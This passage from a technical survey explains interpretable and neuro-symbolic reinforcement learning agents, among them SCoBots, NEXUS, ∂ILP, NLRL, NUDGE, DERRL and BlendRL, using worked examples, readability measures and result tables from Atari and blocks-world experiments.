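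### Fixed and random layouts

Garnelo and colleagues trained agents for up to 1,000 epochs of 100 steps and compared them with a DQN. Their main measure was the percentage of collected objects that were crosses, so an agent that ignores the difference between crosses and circles scores about 50%.

| Training layout | Test layout | Symbolic agent | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed grid | fixed grid | about 70% | 100% |
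| random | random | about 70% | about 50% |
| fixed grid | random | about 70% | about 50% |

On the fixed grid, the DQN quickly found a diagonal path that touched only crosses. An agent can follow such a path without recognising crosses, but the path is useless on a random layout. The symbolic agent had an effective policy for random layouts after about 200 epochs, while the DQN was still at chance after 1,000. The comparison slightly favours the symbolic agent because the learning curves leave out its 5,000 pre-training images, which equal 50 epochs' worth of frames, but this does not change the outcome. Garnelo and colleagues did not train the DQN for long enough to find out whether it would eventually learn the random game.

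The symbolic agent's decision procedure is readable, but its performance is modest. Three of every ten objects it collected were circles, even on a grid that never changed. Garnelo and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring distant objects can leave the agent with a policy that is only locally optimal.

### Two repairs from common sense

In *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense*, d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso (2018) found two faults in how the prototype uses its tables. Both faults are easy to state because the tables are readable.

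The first concerns credit assignment. When the agent touches a cross while a circle is nearby, the reward of +1 updates both the agent–cross and agent–circle tables, which credits the circle with a reward it did not cause. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues changed the rule so that a non-zero reward updates only the entry for the object the agent touched.

The second fault comes from adding the tables together. Each table's values are based on the agent heading straight for that table's object, but the agent can't head straight for every object at once. Suppose one cross is immediately to the agent's left, and two more are to its right, each two columns away and one row up or down. With the same idealised tables as before, moving left scores 1 + 0.66 + 0.66 = 2.31 and moving right scores 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.43. The agent therefore moves away from the cross beside it, although collecting that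 one first would earn more in total (2.19 against 1.90, with later rewards discounted).

D'Avila Garcez and colleagues divide each Q-value by the squared distance to the object before adding the values together. In the example, left now scores 1 + 1.31/5 = 1.26 and right scores 0.81 + 1.62/5 = 1.13, so the agent takes the nearby cross. They claim only that nearby objects usually matter more, not that this always gives the best action.

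With both repairs, an agent trained on the fixed grid collected almost 100% crosses on random layouts. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues compared this with 70% for the 2016 prototype and 50% for the DQN, but they took those two figures from the 2016 paper. Their own program received the type and position of every object directly, so it had no vision stage that could make mistakes. The fairer comparison is with their simplified version of the prototype, which also received the symbols directly. It scored only 15%, because it collected nothing in many runs. Each repair helped on its own, but the high scores required both.

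They also criticise the percentage as a measure because an agent that collects one cross and then avoids everything else scores 100%. They therefore report accumulated reward as well.

In a last experiment, their agent learned on a small board where it could reach the cross by moving up and to the right. On a second board the same moves led through a circle, and the agent hit the circle first in every game. During training it had never moved up from below a circle, so it had no Q-value for doing so. A person would have concluded from the first board that circles are bad. The agent's tables have no entry for that general rule, even though "circle" is one of its symbols, because they contain only values for particular actions in particular relative positions.

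### SCoBots: objects, relations, then a decision tree

Tables become impractical in Atari games, where a screen may contain a dozen moving objects with many possible positions and speeds. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) introduces Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots) for such games. A *concept bottleneck* is a layer of human-named concepts through which all information must pass before the decision. Researchers had used it mainly to classify images, where the concepts are properties of single objects. SCoBots add a second bottleneck for relations between objects.

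The first stage produces a list of objects with each one's class, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation. In the experiments, this list came from software that reads the game's memory rather than from a trained vision network.

The second stage applies a fixed list of functions to the objects. The functions include the distance between two objects along each axis, the straight-line distance, speed, velocity, the name of a colour, the midpoint between two objects, and the point where one object's path will meet another's position. People, not the agent, write these functions and can add more.

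The third stage selects an action using a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Gradient methods train neural networks well but cannot directly train an ordinary decision tree, so Delfosse and colleagues first train a small network, with two layers of 64 units, on the relations. They then use an algorithm called VIPER to *distil* the network, which means fitting a tree to its actions. The tree replaces the network and plays the game by itself, so a person who reads the tree is reading the agent's actual policy.

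In the game Skiing, for example, the agent must steer between pairs of flags. In one state it chose RIGHT because the signed horizontal distance between the player and the left flag was greater than 15 pixels. This reason is sensible and uses concepts a skier would recognise.

The tree depends on the relations more than a network does. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the second stage, the tree-based agents got worse in six of nine games, but the network-based versions got noticeably worse in only one. A network can subtract one position from another in its first layer, while a tree that tests one number at a time can only approximate "the flag is more than 15 pixels away" with a series of tests on the two positions, which is longer and harder to read.

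Even with relations, the trees can grow large. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) reprints a SCoBots tree for Pong with about thirty leaves. One of its tests subtracts the opponent's vertical position from the ball's horizontal position. Both terms have names, but their difference is hard to interpret. Several other tests lead to the same action whether the answer is yes or no.

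Redundant tests of this kind are easy to remove. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks for standard control tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves (end points), then pruned them. Their method removes the branches the agent visits least, runs the smaller tree in the task, and keeps the cut only if the reward has not fallen too far. On a lunar-landing task, the reward averaged 236 with 1,024 leaves and 206 with 32, although it varied widely at both sizes. On harder tasks, distillation had already lowered the reward before any pruning. A tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, scored 5,023, while the network it imitated scored 8,898. Ringer and Tokic measured readability only by counting leaves. They note that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one, and they defer tests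 with human readers to future work.

### How a user edits the agent

Named concepts also let people change an agent without retraining it blindly. Delfosse and colleagues describe two kinds of intervention.

The user can *prune* the agent's inputs and outputs before training by deleting objects, their properties, relation functions or unneeded actions, or by preventing a function from applying to certain pairs of objects. In Pong, the tree showed that the agent was moving based on the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. After the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, the retrained agent learned to play without that cue.

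The user can also add a *concept-based reward*. It is a weighted sum of relations,

R = Σ α_g · g,

where g is the value of a relation and the user chooses its weight α_g. A positive weight encourages the agent to increase g, and a negative one encourages the agent to reduce it. In Pong, a player that moves at random needs about 2,230 steps on average to score its first point. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, an agent at the start of training made a winning shot about every 820 steps.

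In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to the top platform and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points. Unguided agents and plain deep networks scored well without finishing the level. Guided SCoBots always finished it, but the researchers had given them an extra reward for moving up and for moving left or right, depending on the platform. That reward nearly describes the route, so the result shows that people can steer the agent but is only weak evidence of what the agent can discover.

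In Skiing, the screen shows how many gates the player has passed, but the game gives the reward for them only at the end, so an agent can hardly tell which of its moves earned the points. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the player's horizontal distances to the two nearest flags. Both terms of this reward were easy to understand, but its designers did not foresee that the agent would learn to stop between the flags and stay there. After they added a term for speed, the agent averaged −6,530 points, against −4,336 for a human and −17,098 for random play.

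A user may also want to correct a concept while the agent is acting, for instance when the agent has misjudged a distance. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm for choosing an agent's concepts. In the experiment, the agents and their concept detectors were deliberately undertrained, and some of the detected values were then replaced with the true ones. After these corrections, agents with the algorithm's concepts earned more reward than agents with concepts chosen in other ways. The advantage was 87% in MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds, and 40% in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, but only 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. The benefit of correcting a concept evidently depends on the task and on how much the decision relies on that concept.

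### NEXUS: rules that choose skills

Most of the tests in the Pong tree concern small paddle adjustments. Emunds and colleagues argue that symbolic policies become unreadable because they have to specify every button press. Their agent, NEXUS (Neural Execution Under Symbols), uses rules only to choose between *skills*, such as "surface" or "fight enemies". Each skill has its own neural network, which chooses the button presses.

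Seaquest is their main example. The player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, picks up divers, and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. At every step the agent receives a list of objects, selects a skill by applying rules to the list, and lets that skill's network choose the action. The rules amount to this:

1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
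3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Each skill has its own reward function, written as a few lines of code about objects. All the skills learn from the same experience, including steps when they were not in control. If the submarine happens to surface and refill its oxygen while the fighting skill is active, the surfacing skill learns from that step too. This works because Q-learning can learn about one policy from actions chosen by another.

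Emunds and colleagues compare three versions of the component that chooses the skill, which they call the *meta-policy*.

| Meta-policy | How it chooses a skill | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | a network estimates the game score each skill will lead to | which skill is active |
| Symbolic | fixed rules pick exactly one | which skill is active, and the rule that picked it |
| Neuro-symbolic | rules admit one or more skills, and a network picks among those | which skills the rules admitted, but not always why one of them won |

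The neuro-symbolic version is for situations in which several skills make sense. If a diver and a shark are both nearby, its rules allow both rescuing and fighting, and the network chooses between them. When Emunds and colleagues replaced the network with a random choice among the allowed skills, performance dropped in both Seaquest and Kangaroo, so the unreadable part of this meta-policy contributes to performance.

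GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, drafted the skills, most of the reward functions and the symbolic rules. For Seaquest and Kangaroo, it received the game's manual and a description of the object list. The researchers kept much of the structure of its drafts but made many changes. For Seaquest, they reduced four skills to three, reordered the rules, and set the distances and oxygen levels at which the rules apply. For Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights, they wrote all the skill rewards by hand. They also derived the neuro-symbolic rules by hand for every game.

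One draft of the code calculated the number of divers aboard as six minus the number visible in the water. With no divers on the screen, the agent would have assumed all six were aboard and headed for the surface. The final version uses the game's own counter. Someone who checks the code can find this kind of mistake more easily than they could in a network's weights.

### Results on normal and simplified games

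Emunds and colleagues compared NEXUS with two plain deep agents, PPO and PQN, a parallel variant of DQN. All three agents received object lists instead of pixels. Besides the game score, the researchers measured progress towards the goal stated in the manual, using the number of divers rescued in Seaquest and the share of the level completed in Kangaroo.

The trained NEXUS agents were also tested on easier versions of the games, without further training. In Seaquest and Kangaroo, the easier version had no threats. Many agents do poorly on such tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduced more than 200 variations of Atari games, many of them trivial for people, and found that both deep and symbolic agents largely failed to adapt.

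| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers | Score without threats | Divers without threats | Kangaroo level completed | Completed without threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 4.7 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |

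On the normal games, even the neural version of NEXUS outperformed both plain agents, so part of the gain comes from dividing the task into skills rather than from the rules. The skill rewards alone are not enough. When Emunds and colleagues gave an ordinary PQN the same rewards, mixed in three different ways, it fell well short of NEXUS in both games.

The rules make the clearest difference in Seaquest without enemies. All three agents without rules scored zero, while the symbolic version rescued more than three times as many divers as in the normal game. With no enemy on the screen, its second rule never applies and its third sends the submarine to the divers. The neuro-symbolic version improved much less, probably in part because its rules always allow the fighting skill, even when there are no enemies.

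In Kangaroo, however, the symbolic version completed only 52% of the level without threats, down from 84%, and did worse than the neural one. Fixed rules evidently do not guarantee robustness. If a skill's network behaves badly in a scene without monkeys, the rules above it can only select another skill. In Crafter, all three versions of NEXUS performed as well as before or better when the need to drink was removed. They had also learned all five of their skills in the normal game, whereas PQN concentrated on some of them.

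These averages come from six training runs and vary widely. Other symbolic agents beat NEXUS on some measures. BlendRL, which mixes logical rules with a neural policy, rescued more divers in both versions of Seaquest, and both BlendRL and the logic agent NUDGE got further in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute these two agents' results on the simplified games largely to extensive hand-written logic. NEXUS needs less hand-written logic but gives less detail about individual actions.

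### Counting the checks behind a decision

To measure how readable the rules are, Emunds and colleagues use *average decision path length*, the average number of conditions a person has to check to arrive at a decision. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, introduced it for decision trees. They wanted models that people could simulate in reasonable time, and this number counts the steps. For a tree and a set of N real inputs x₁, …, x_N, it is

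(1/N) Σ (number of tests on the path that xₙ takes through the tree).

Wu and colleagues preferred the average path length over real inputs to a count of all the nodes in a tree. A tree may need a long branch for a few unusual cases and still be quick to use on most inputs, and the average reflects this.

Emunds and colleagues instead compute it by treating every path as equally likely, regardless of how often the agent takes it. For the four Seaquest rules, they count one check if low oxygen triggers the first rule. The second rule takes three checks, two for the first rule's failed conditions and one for the enemy. The third and fourth outcomes take four each. The average is (1 + 3 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3.

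They compare this with the Seaquest rules of NUDGE, from *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023). NUDGE's rules choose actions directly. For example, one rule is to fire left if an enemy is visible on the left at the same depth and the submarine faces left. A reader who starts at the top must make 1 check to get through the first rule and 46 to get through all sixteen. The average of these running totals is 23.56 checks (377/16).

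| Policy | Rules | Predicates | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The difference is large, but the numbers are less exact than they look. NUDGE evaluates all its rules together rather than in order, using learned weights, and converts the results into action probabilities. Reproducing its choice would therefore require all 46 checks and the weights. Treating all paths equally also leaves out the feature that Wu and colleagues considered an advantage, because the figures don't show how many checks a typical moment of play requires.

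Within NEXUS, the neuro-symbolic version has the lowest count, at 2.5 checks, but it explains less than the symbolic version. After those checks, a network may still have to choose between the remaining skills, and the measure leaves out that choice because it counts only the steps a person can follow.

### What the short rules leave to the networks

The main objection to NEXUS is that its rules are short because neural networks handle the rest of the behaviour. NUDGE needs sixteen rules because they cover aiming, firing, dodging and swimming towards a diver. NEXUS moves all of this into its skills, which the rule count doesn't include. In the extreme case, a plain DQN wrapped as a single skill called "play Seaquest" would get a perfect readability score because it would need no rules or checks.

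Emunds and colleagues limit their claims to "why a skill is selected and what it is trained to achieve", not how the skill carries out its task. They distinguish the choice of skill, which a person can trace fully in the symbolic version, from the aim of each skill, which a person can read in its reward function, and from the individual actions, which remain neural. The complexity figures cover only the choice of skill, and no user study has tested whether people understand the agents better.

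The claim holds within that scope, but the scope is narrow in practice. In Seaquest, the neuro-symbolic version spent about 20% of its steps rescuing divers, 7% surfacing and the remaining 73% fighting. Throughout the fighting steps, the active skill has the same name, and nobody can read why the submarine turns, dives, dodges or shoots.

A skill's name can also mislead readers about its aim. The final reward for "fight enemies" is +1 whenever the game score rises and −1 for a lost life. In Seaquest the score rises for other reasons too, and the symbolic version earned 9,417 points with no enemies in the water. Someone who reads only the rule will think the skill is about combat. Reading the reward function would correct this, but even a correct reward function specifies only what training encouraged, and the network may have learned a shortcut.

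In DoorKey, the choice of skills affects how much the rules explain. A NEXUS-style agent for that world might have three skills: fetch a key, open the door and go to the green square. Its rules would be to go to the square if the door is open, otherwise to open the door if the agent is carrying a key, and otherwise to fetch a key. These rules are correct and take fewer than two checks on average. But the colour-matching agent and the nearest-key agent could both use them, because the choice between the blue key and the yellow one happens inside the network for "fetch a key". To make that choice readable, the rule has to select the key by its colour, so that the network only controls the movement towards it.

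## Policies learned as logical rules

Agents can learn logical rules from reward instead of getting them from a programmer or a language model. Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a version of DoorKey, where it learned to pick up a key if the key is the same colour as the door and the agent is carrying nothing. No network chooses between the keys, so a person can read the agent's policy directly from its rules.

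Because the rules contain variables, they also apply to any number of keys and doors.

Logical rules are hard to learn with the methods used to train neural networks, because those methods work by adjusting quantities in small steps, and a program either contains a rule or doesn't.

### Rules from examples

*Inductive logic programming* (ILP) is the older field of learning rules from examples. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) defines an ILP problem by three sets of ground facts: background facts B, positive examples P and negative examples N. A solution is a set of rules R that, together with B, entails every example in P and none in N. A program can test whether the rules entail an example by *forward chaining*, which means applying the rules to the facts repeatedly until nothing new follows, and then checking whether the example is among the results.

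One example is the blocks world, a standard test for such methods. Suppose block c is on b, b is on a, and a is on the floor, with a fourth block, d, alone on the floor. The agent should get every block onto the floor, and can move a block only if nothing is on top of it. The target predicate is unstack(X), which means that the agent should move block X to the floor now.

- Background: on(a,floor), on(b,a), on(c,b), on(d,floor), top(c), top(d), and block(X) for each of the four blocks
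- Positive example: unstack(c)
- Negative examples: unstack(a), unstack(b), unstack(d)

| Conditions for unstack(X) | Blocks it selects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| top(X) | c, d | wrong: d is already on the floor |
| on(X,Y), block(Y) | b, c | wrong: b has c on top of it |
| top(X), on(X,Y), block(Y) | c | a solution |

The third rule also works for a tower of ten blocks. The statement unstack(c) alone would satisfy the definition too, but it only repeats the example. ILP systems avoid this by favouring short, general programs, and Evans and Grefenstette's system does not allow constants in its rules.

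Their system also requires exactly two conditions per rule, so it would need a helper predicate to express the solution:

`stacked(X) :- on(X,Y), block(Y).`

`unstack(X) :- top(X), stacked(X).`

Creating a predicate that nobody supplied, such as `stacked`, is called *predicate invention*. A learning program would give the predicate a name like `pred1`, and a person would have to work out what it means.

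### Adding rules to Q-learning

A reinforcement-learning agent receives rewards but no list of correct and incorrect actions. *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Dzeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, 2001) extended a method that Dzeroski and De Raedt had introduced with Hendrik Blockeel in 1998. The paper's agent learned to plan in the blocks world without being given the effects of its actions.

The agent plays an episode and computes a Q-value for each state and action with the usual update rule. A relational learner then fits a *relational regression tree* to these values. The tree's tests are logical conditions with variables, such as whether X stands on another block. *Relational Reinforcement Learning via Sampling the Space* explains that the tree divides the possible state descriptions into regions and assigns one constant Q-value to each. The tree therefore replaces the table of Q-values,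 and one branch can cover thousands of states.

However, Q-values generalise poorly to larger problems because they depend on the distance to the goal. Unstacking a tower of four blocks takes three moves, so with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the end, the first move is worth 0.9² = 0.81. With seven blocks, it is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59. One leaf can't store both values, although moving the top block to the floor is the right action in both cases. Dzeroski and colleagues therefore also trained trees that only classify actions as optimal or not. They also included the goal in the description, so that what the agent learned about putting a on b could help it put c on d.

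These early systems chose their tests by search and could not use gradient methods. Jiang and Luo (2019) add in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* that people usually supplied the helper predicates, such as the number of blocks, instead of having the agent invent them.

### Differentiable rule learning, step by step

Evans and Grefenstette, both then at DeepMind, built ∂ILP, a system that replaces the yes-or-no parts of inductive logic programming (ILP) with numbers that gradient descent can adjust.

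1. *Soft facts.* Every possible ground fact has a value between 0 and 1, which represents how confident the system is that the fact is true.
2. *Candidate rules.* A *template* for each predicate fixes how many extra variables its rules may contain and whether they may use invented predicates. The program generates every rule that fits the template.
3. *Weights.* The candidates for a predicate receive adjustable weights, which a softmax function turns into positive numbers that add up to 1.
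4. *Forward chaining.* The system applies all the candidates at once and averages their conclusions by weight. It adds the results to the existing values and repeats the process a fixed number of times.
5. *Gradient descent.* The system compares the final values with the labels, 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

One step of forward chaining can be worked out by hand for blocks c and d. Suppose a camera system is 80% sure that c stands on b and 90% sure that d stands on the floor. To keep the example to one step, suppose also that the values of `stacked` are already known. There are two candidate rules, each with a weight of 0.5:

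- A: `unstack(X) :- top(X), on(X,Y).`
- B: `unstack(X) :- top(X), stacked(X).`

The value of a rule's conclusion is the product of the values of its conditions. If a condition contains an extra variable, such as Y, the system uses whichever object gives the highest product.

| Block | top(X) | best on(X,Y) | stacked(X) | Rule A | Rule B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
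| d | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The system combines the old value x of each fact with the newly derived value y as x + y − xy. Since unstack(c) and unstack(d) both start at 0, they take their derived values, 0.8 and 0.5. The first should be 1 and the second 0, so the cross-entropy errors are −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and −ln(1 − 0.5) = 0.69. If the weight of rule B rises to 0.9, the value for c stays the same, but the value for d falls to 0.18 and its error to 0.20. Gradient descent therefore shifts the weight towards B. After training, a person reads the program by listing the rules with the largest weights.

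With soft values, a second step would derive the same two conclusions again and raise their values from 0.8 to 0.96 and from 0.5 to 0.75, because the formula counts a repeated derivation as new evidence. This problem disappears when all the facts and weights are close to 0 or 1.

Evans and Grefenstette's system defines each predicate by two rules and stores a weight for every possible pair of rules, which uses so much memory that predicates can have at most two arguments. But it tolerates errors in the training data that would make a traditional ILP system fail. They report reasonable performance with up to 20% of the training examples mislabelled.

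### Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning

Jiang and Luo turned this kind of rule learner into a policy by training its weights on rewards instead of labels, using an ordinary policy-gradient method. An *encoder* converts the state into facts, the rules derive a value for every possible action, such as move(a,b), and a *decoder* converts these values into probabilities. In the experiments, the encoder was hand-written code. Jiang and Luo also attached weights to single rules instead of pairs, which saves memory.

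The decoder's design affects how readable the learned rules are. If move(a,b) has a value of 0.03 and the other 24 actions have 0, dividing by the total would give move(a,b) a probability of 1, so the agent could choose it every time despite its low value. The decoder instead divides the missing 0.97 equally among all 25 actions, which gives move(a,b) a probability of only 0.03 + 0.039 = 0.069. To act reliably, the agent has to raise the weights of its rules towards 1, which makes the rules readable.

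In one task, STACK, the agent had to pile four separate blocks into one column. It received 1 for finishing and −0.02 for each step before that. It learned these rules:

| Weight | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.964 | `pred1(X,Y) :- on(X,Z), top(Y)` | X is a block, and Y has nothing on top of it |
| 0.970 | `pred2(X) :- on(X,Y), isFloor(Y)` | X stands on the floor |
| 0.960 | `pred3(X) :- on(X,Y), pred1(Y,X)` | X is the top of a column at least two blocks high |
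| 0.923 | `pred4(X,Y) :- pred2(X), pred1(Y,X)` | X is alone on the floor, and Y is a block |
| 0.903 | `move(X,Y) :- pred3(Y), pred4(X,Y)` | put a lone block on a column at least two blocks high |

The meanings in the last column take some effort to work out, and Jiang and Luo concede that `pred1` has no natural interpretation. But the rules reveal a flaw that the score alone would not. At the start of the task, all the blocks are on the floor, so there is no column two blocks high and no rule applies. The agent therefore moves at random. Twelve of the 25 possible moves put one block on another, so the agent wastes about one move on average. This lowers its return by about 0.02, which is most of the gap between its average return of 0.910 and the best possible 0.940.

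In a second environment, a 5 × 5 grid with a cliff, the agent should never move left. Its rule for moving left requires a number that is its own successor. Since no such number exists, the rule never applies.

Jiang and Luo then tested the agents on new arrangements and with more blocks, without further training. The tasks included UNSTACK, which reverses STACK, and ON, which requires putting one particular block on another. They compared these agents with a small plain network.

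| Task | Agent | Training, 4 blocks | Two blocks swapped | 7 blocks | Best possible, 7 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STACK | rules | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.828 | 0.880 |
| | network | 0.940 | −0.980 | −0.980 | |
| UNSTACK | rules | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.868 | 0.880 |
| | network | 0.940 | −0.940 | −0.980 | |
| ON | rules | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.844 | 0.860 |
| | network | 0.920 | −0.980 | −0.980 | |

The rules worked almost as well when the starting arrangement changed, while the network failed even when only two blocks swapped places. This is strong evidence that the rules generalise, but weaker evidence that networks do not, because each network trained from a single starting arrangement and could earn a perfect score by memorising one sequence of moves. The experiment does not show how well a network would do after training on many arrangements.

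### NUDGE: a trained network guides the search

Templates generate many useless rules, and their number grows quickly with the number of objects and relations. NUDGE uses a trained network to find promising rules first. Delfosse and colleagues begin with a deep agent that plays well and a very general rule for each action, such as "jump if there is an agent and an enemy". The search adds one condition at a time and scores each new rule by how closely its action probabilities match the network's over a collection of states. It divides this score by a measure of how often the rule's conditions hold, so that vague rules don't score highly just because they nearly always apply.

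The best rules go on to the next round. When the search ends, the program gives the surviving rules random weights and trains those weights on reward. The network helps choose the candidate rules but is not part of the final policy.

In GetOut, a game in which the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy, NUDGE learned five rules:

| Weight | Action | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
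| 0.574 | jump | an enemy is close |
| 0.315 | left | the agent has no key, and the key is to its left |
| 0.291 | right | the agent has no key, and the key is to its right |
| 0.296 | left | the agent has the key, and the door is to its left |
| 0.562 | right | the agent has the key, and the door is to its right |

These rules are much easier to read than the STACK program because NUDGE does not invent predicates. But a reader also has to consider the weights. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents with the same rules and every weight set to 1. In Loot, a game about opening chests with matching keys, such an agent scored 0.51, about the same as random play (0.57), while NUDGE scored 5.66. Much of the policy evidently depends on how the rules are weighted against each other, which is harder to follow than any single rule.

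The rules' descriptive names, which the researchers added for clarity, also need to be checked against the rules' conditions. In 3Fishes, the agent should eat a smaller fish and dodge a bigger one, but the conditions of the rule named `up_to_eat` require the other fish to be bigger than the agent. A reader who trusted the name would misunderstand the policy.

Without retraining, NUDGE also outscored a plain deep agent in changed versions of the games. When the chests in Loot changed colour, NUDGE scored 5.63 and the deep agent 0.83. In a larger GetOut world with five enemies, the scores were 3.60 and −20.88. In a version of 3Fishes where colour instead of size determined which fish was edible, they were 3.26 and −0.37, but the researchers had replaced NUDGE's size predicate with a colour predicate by hand. This last result therefore shows how easily people can edit the rules, not that the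 agent adapted by itself.

### DERRL: weights on conditions instead of rules

Hazra and De Raedt's system, DERRL, generates rules with a small network instead of listing complete rules in advance. For each action, the network outputs the probability that each possible condition belongs in the rule. The program samples a rule from these probabilities, uses it to act, and adjusts the network according to the reward. After training, the rules are fixed and people can ignore the network.

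To calculate how well a rule applies, DERRL adds up the probabilities of the conditions that are true, subtracts the number of conditions, adds 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. Suppose a rule has three conditions, each with a probability of 0.9. If all three are true, its value is 2.7 − 3 + 1 = 0.7. If one is false, the result is 1.8 − 3 + 1 = −0.2, so the value is 0 and the rule does not apply, as in ordinary logic. A softmax then converts the values of all the actions into the agent's probabilities of choosing them.

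For the task of putting one particular block on another, DERRL learned two rules:

`move(X,Y) :- top(X), on(X,Z), isFloor(Y).`

`move(X,Y) :- top(X), top(Y), goal_on(X,Y).`

The first rule unstacks blocks onto the floor, and the second makes the final move once both blocks are free. The first rule does not apply to a block that is already on the floor, because DERRL requires different variables to stand for different things. Y is the floor, so Z has to be a block. A reader who doesn't know this convention could misread the rule.

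Hazra and De Raedt compared DERRL with a graph network, a plain network and NLRL, which is Jiang and Luo's method. In the blocks world, the agents trained with three blocks and one fixed goal.

| Test | DERRL | NLRL | Graph network | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world, training | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Blocks world, more blocks | 0.92 | 0.51 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Blocks world, new goal | 0.96 | 0.45 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
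| DoorKey, training | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| DoorKey, more keys and doors | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The plain network did best on the DoorKey grids used for training, but it lost most of its score when there were more keys and doors, while DERRL lost almost none. NLRL also uses rules, yet it did much worse than DERRL on new goals. One of its rules moved a block to its target without checking that the target was free, so it failed when the target block was underneath. Logical rules therefore generalise only if the learner finds the right conditions for them.

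The DoorKey agent's actions were "go to and pick up this key", "open this door" and "go to this object", and the environment handled every step of the movement. The rule for choosing a key is therefore fully readable, but the agent did not have to learn how to walk to the key.

### BlendRL: a logic policy beside a pixel policy

Dodging a coconut or lining up a shot is hard to express in rules. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, a paper for the 2025 ICLR conference, therefore train a logic policy and a neural policy together. The logic policy receives a list of objects z, and the neural policy receives the pixels x. The agent acts on a weighted mixture of their action probabilities,

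π(s) = β · π_neural(x) + (1 − β) · π_logic(z),

where a third component, the *blending module*, sets β between 0 and 1 in each state. This module can be a network or a set of weighted rules. In Kangaroo, its rules favour the neural policy when a monkey (weight 0.78) or a coconut (0.51) is close to the player, and the logic policy when nothing is nearby (0.11). The logic policy's own rules cover the route. For example, the player goes right if there is a ladder on the same floor to its right.

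A person interpreting the mixture first checks β to see which policy has more weight, then looks for that policy's reason for the action. Suppose a monkey is close and β is 0.9. The logic policy gives "right" a probability of 0.8 and "punch" 0, while the neural policy gives them 0.1 and 0.7. The mixture gives "right" 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17 and "punch" 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the agent punches, the blending rule explains why the neural policy had more weight, but no rule explains the punch itself. For that, Shindo and colleagues provide a heat map of the pixels that influenced the network. If β were 0.1, "right" would be more likely, and the reader could point to the rule about the ladder to explain it.

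The explanation is clearest when β is close to 0 or 1, but the training objective includes an entropy term, −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β), which is largest at β = 0.5 and so pushes β toward that value. Shindo and colleagues added this term so that the agent would keep using both policies. They note that the module could instead switch strictly, using the neural policy whenever β exceeds 0.5, so that each action would come from only one policy.

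For BlendRL, GPT-4o wrote the predicates, the code that evaluates them and the rules, guided by example rules from NUDGE, and training adjusted the weights. To test whether the neural policy could fill gaps in the rules, the researchers left some facts out of GPT-4o's instructions, such as that the player can punch monkeys in Kangaroo and shoot enemies in Seaquest. The agents still learned to do both. When the researchers removed the enemies or other dangers from three games, BlendRL kept earning points, while a plain deep agent earned none. Since the logic policy already had rules for what remained of each game, this mostly shows that the agent used the rules it had been given.

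### How much of the explanation people write beforehand

The main objection to all these systems is that people write part of the explanation before learning starts. For GetOut, the researchers allowed NUDGE to build rules from six predicates: the type of an object, whether two objects are close, whether one is to the left or right of another, and whether the agent has or does not have the key. The five learned rules use all six. Whoever chose these predicates had already decided what mattered in the game, and the agent only had to combine them. In BlendRL, the combinations also came from outside the agent.

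The vocabulary also limits which explanations are possible. A DoorKey agent with predicates for distance but none for colour can't learn the colour rule. It may instead learn a readable rule about the nearest key. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE can approximate a neural policy only if its language is expressive enough.

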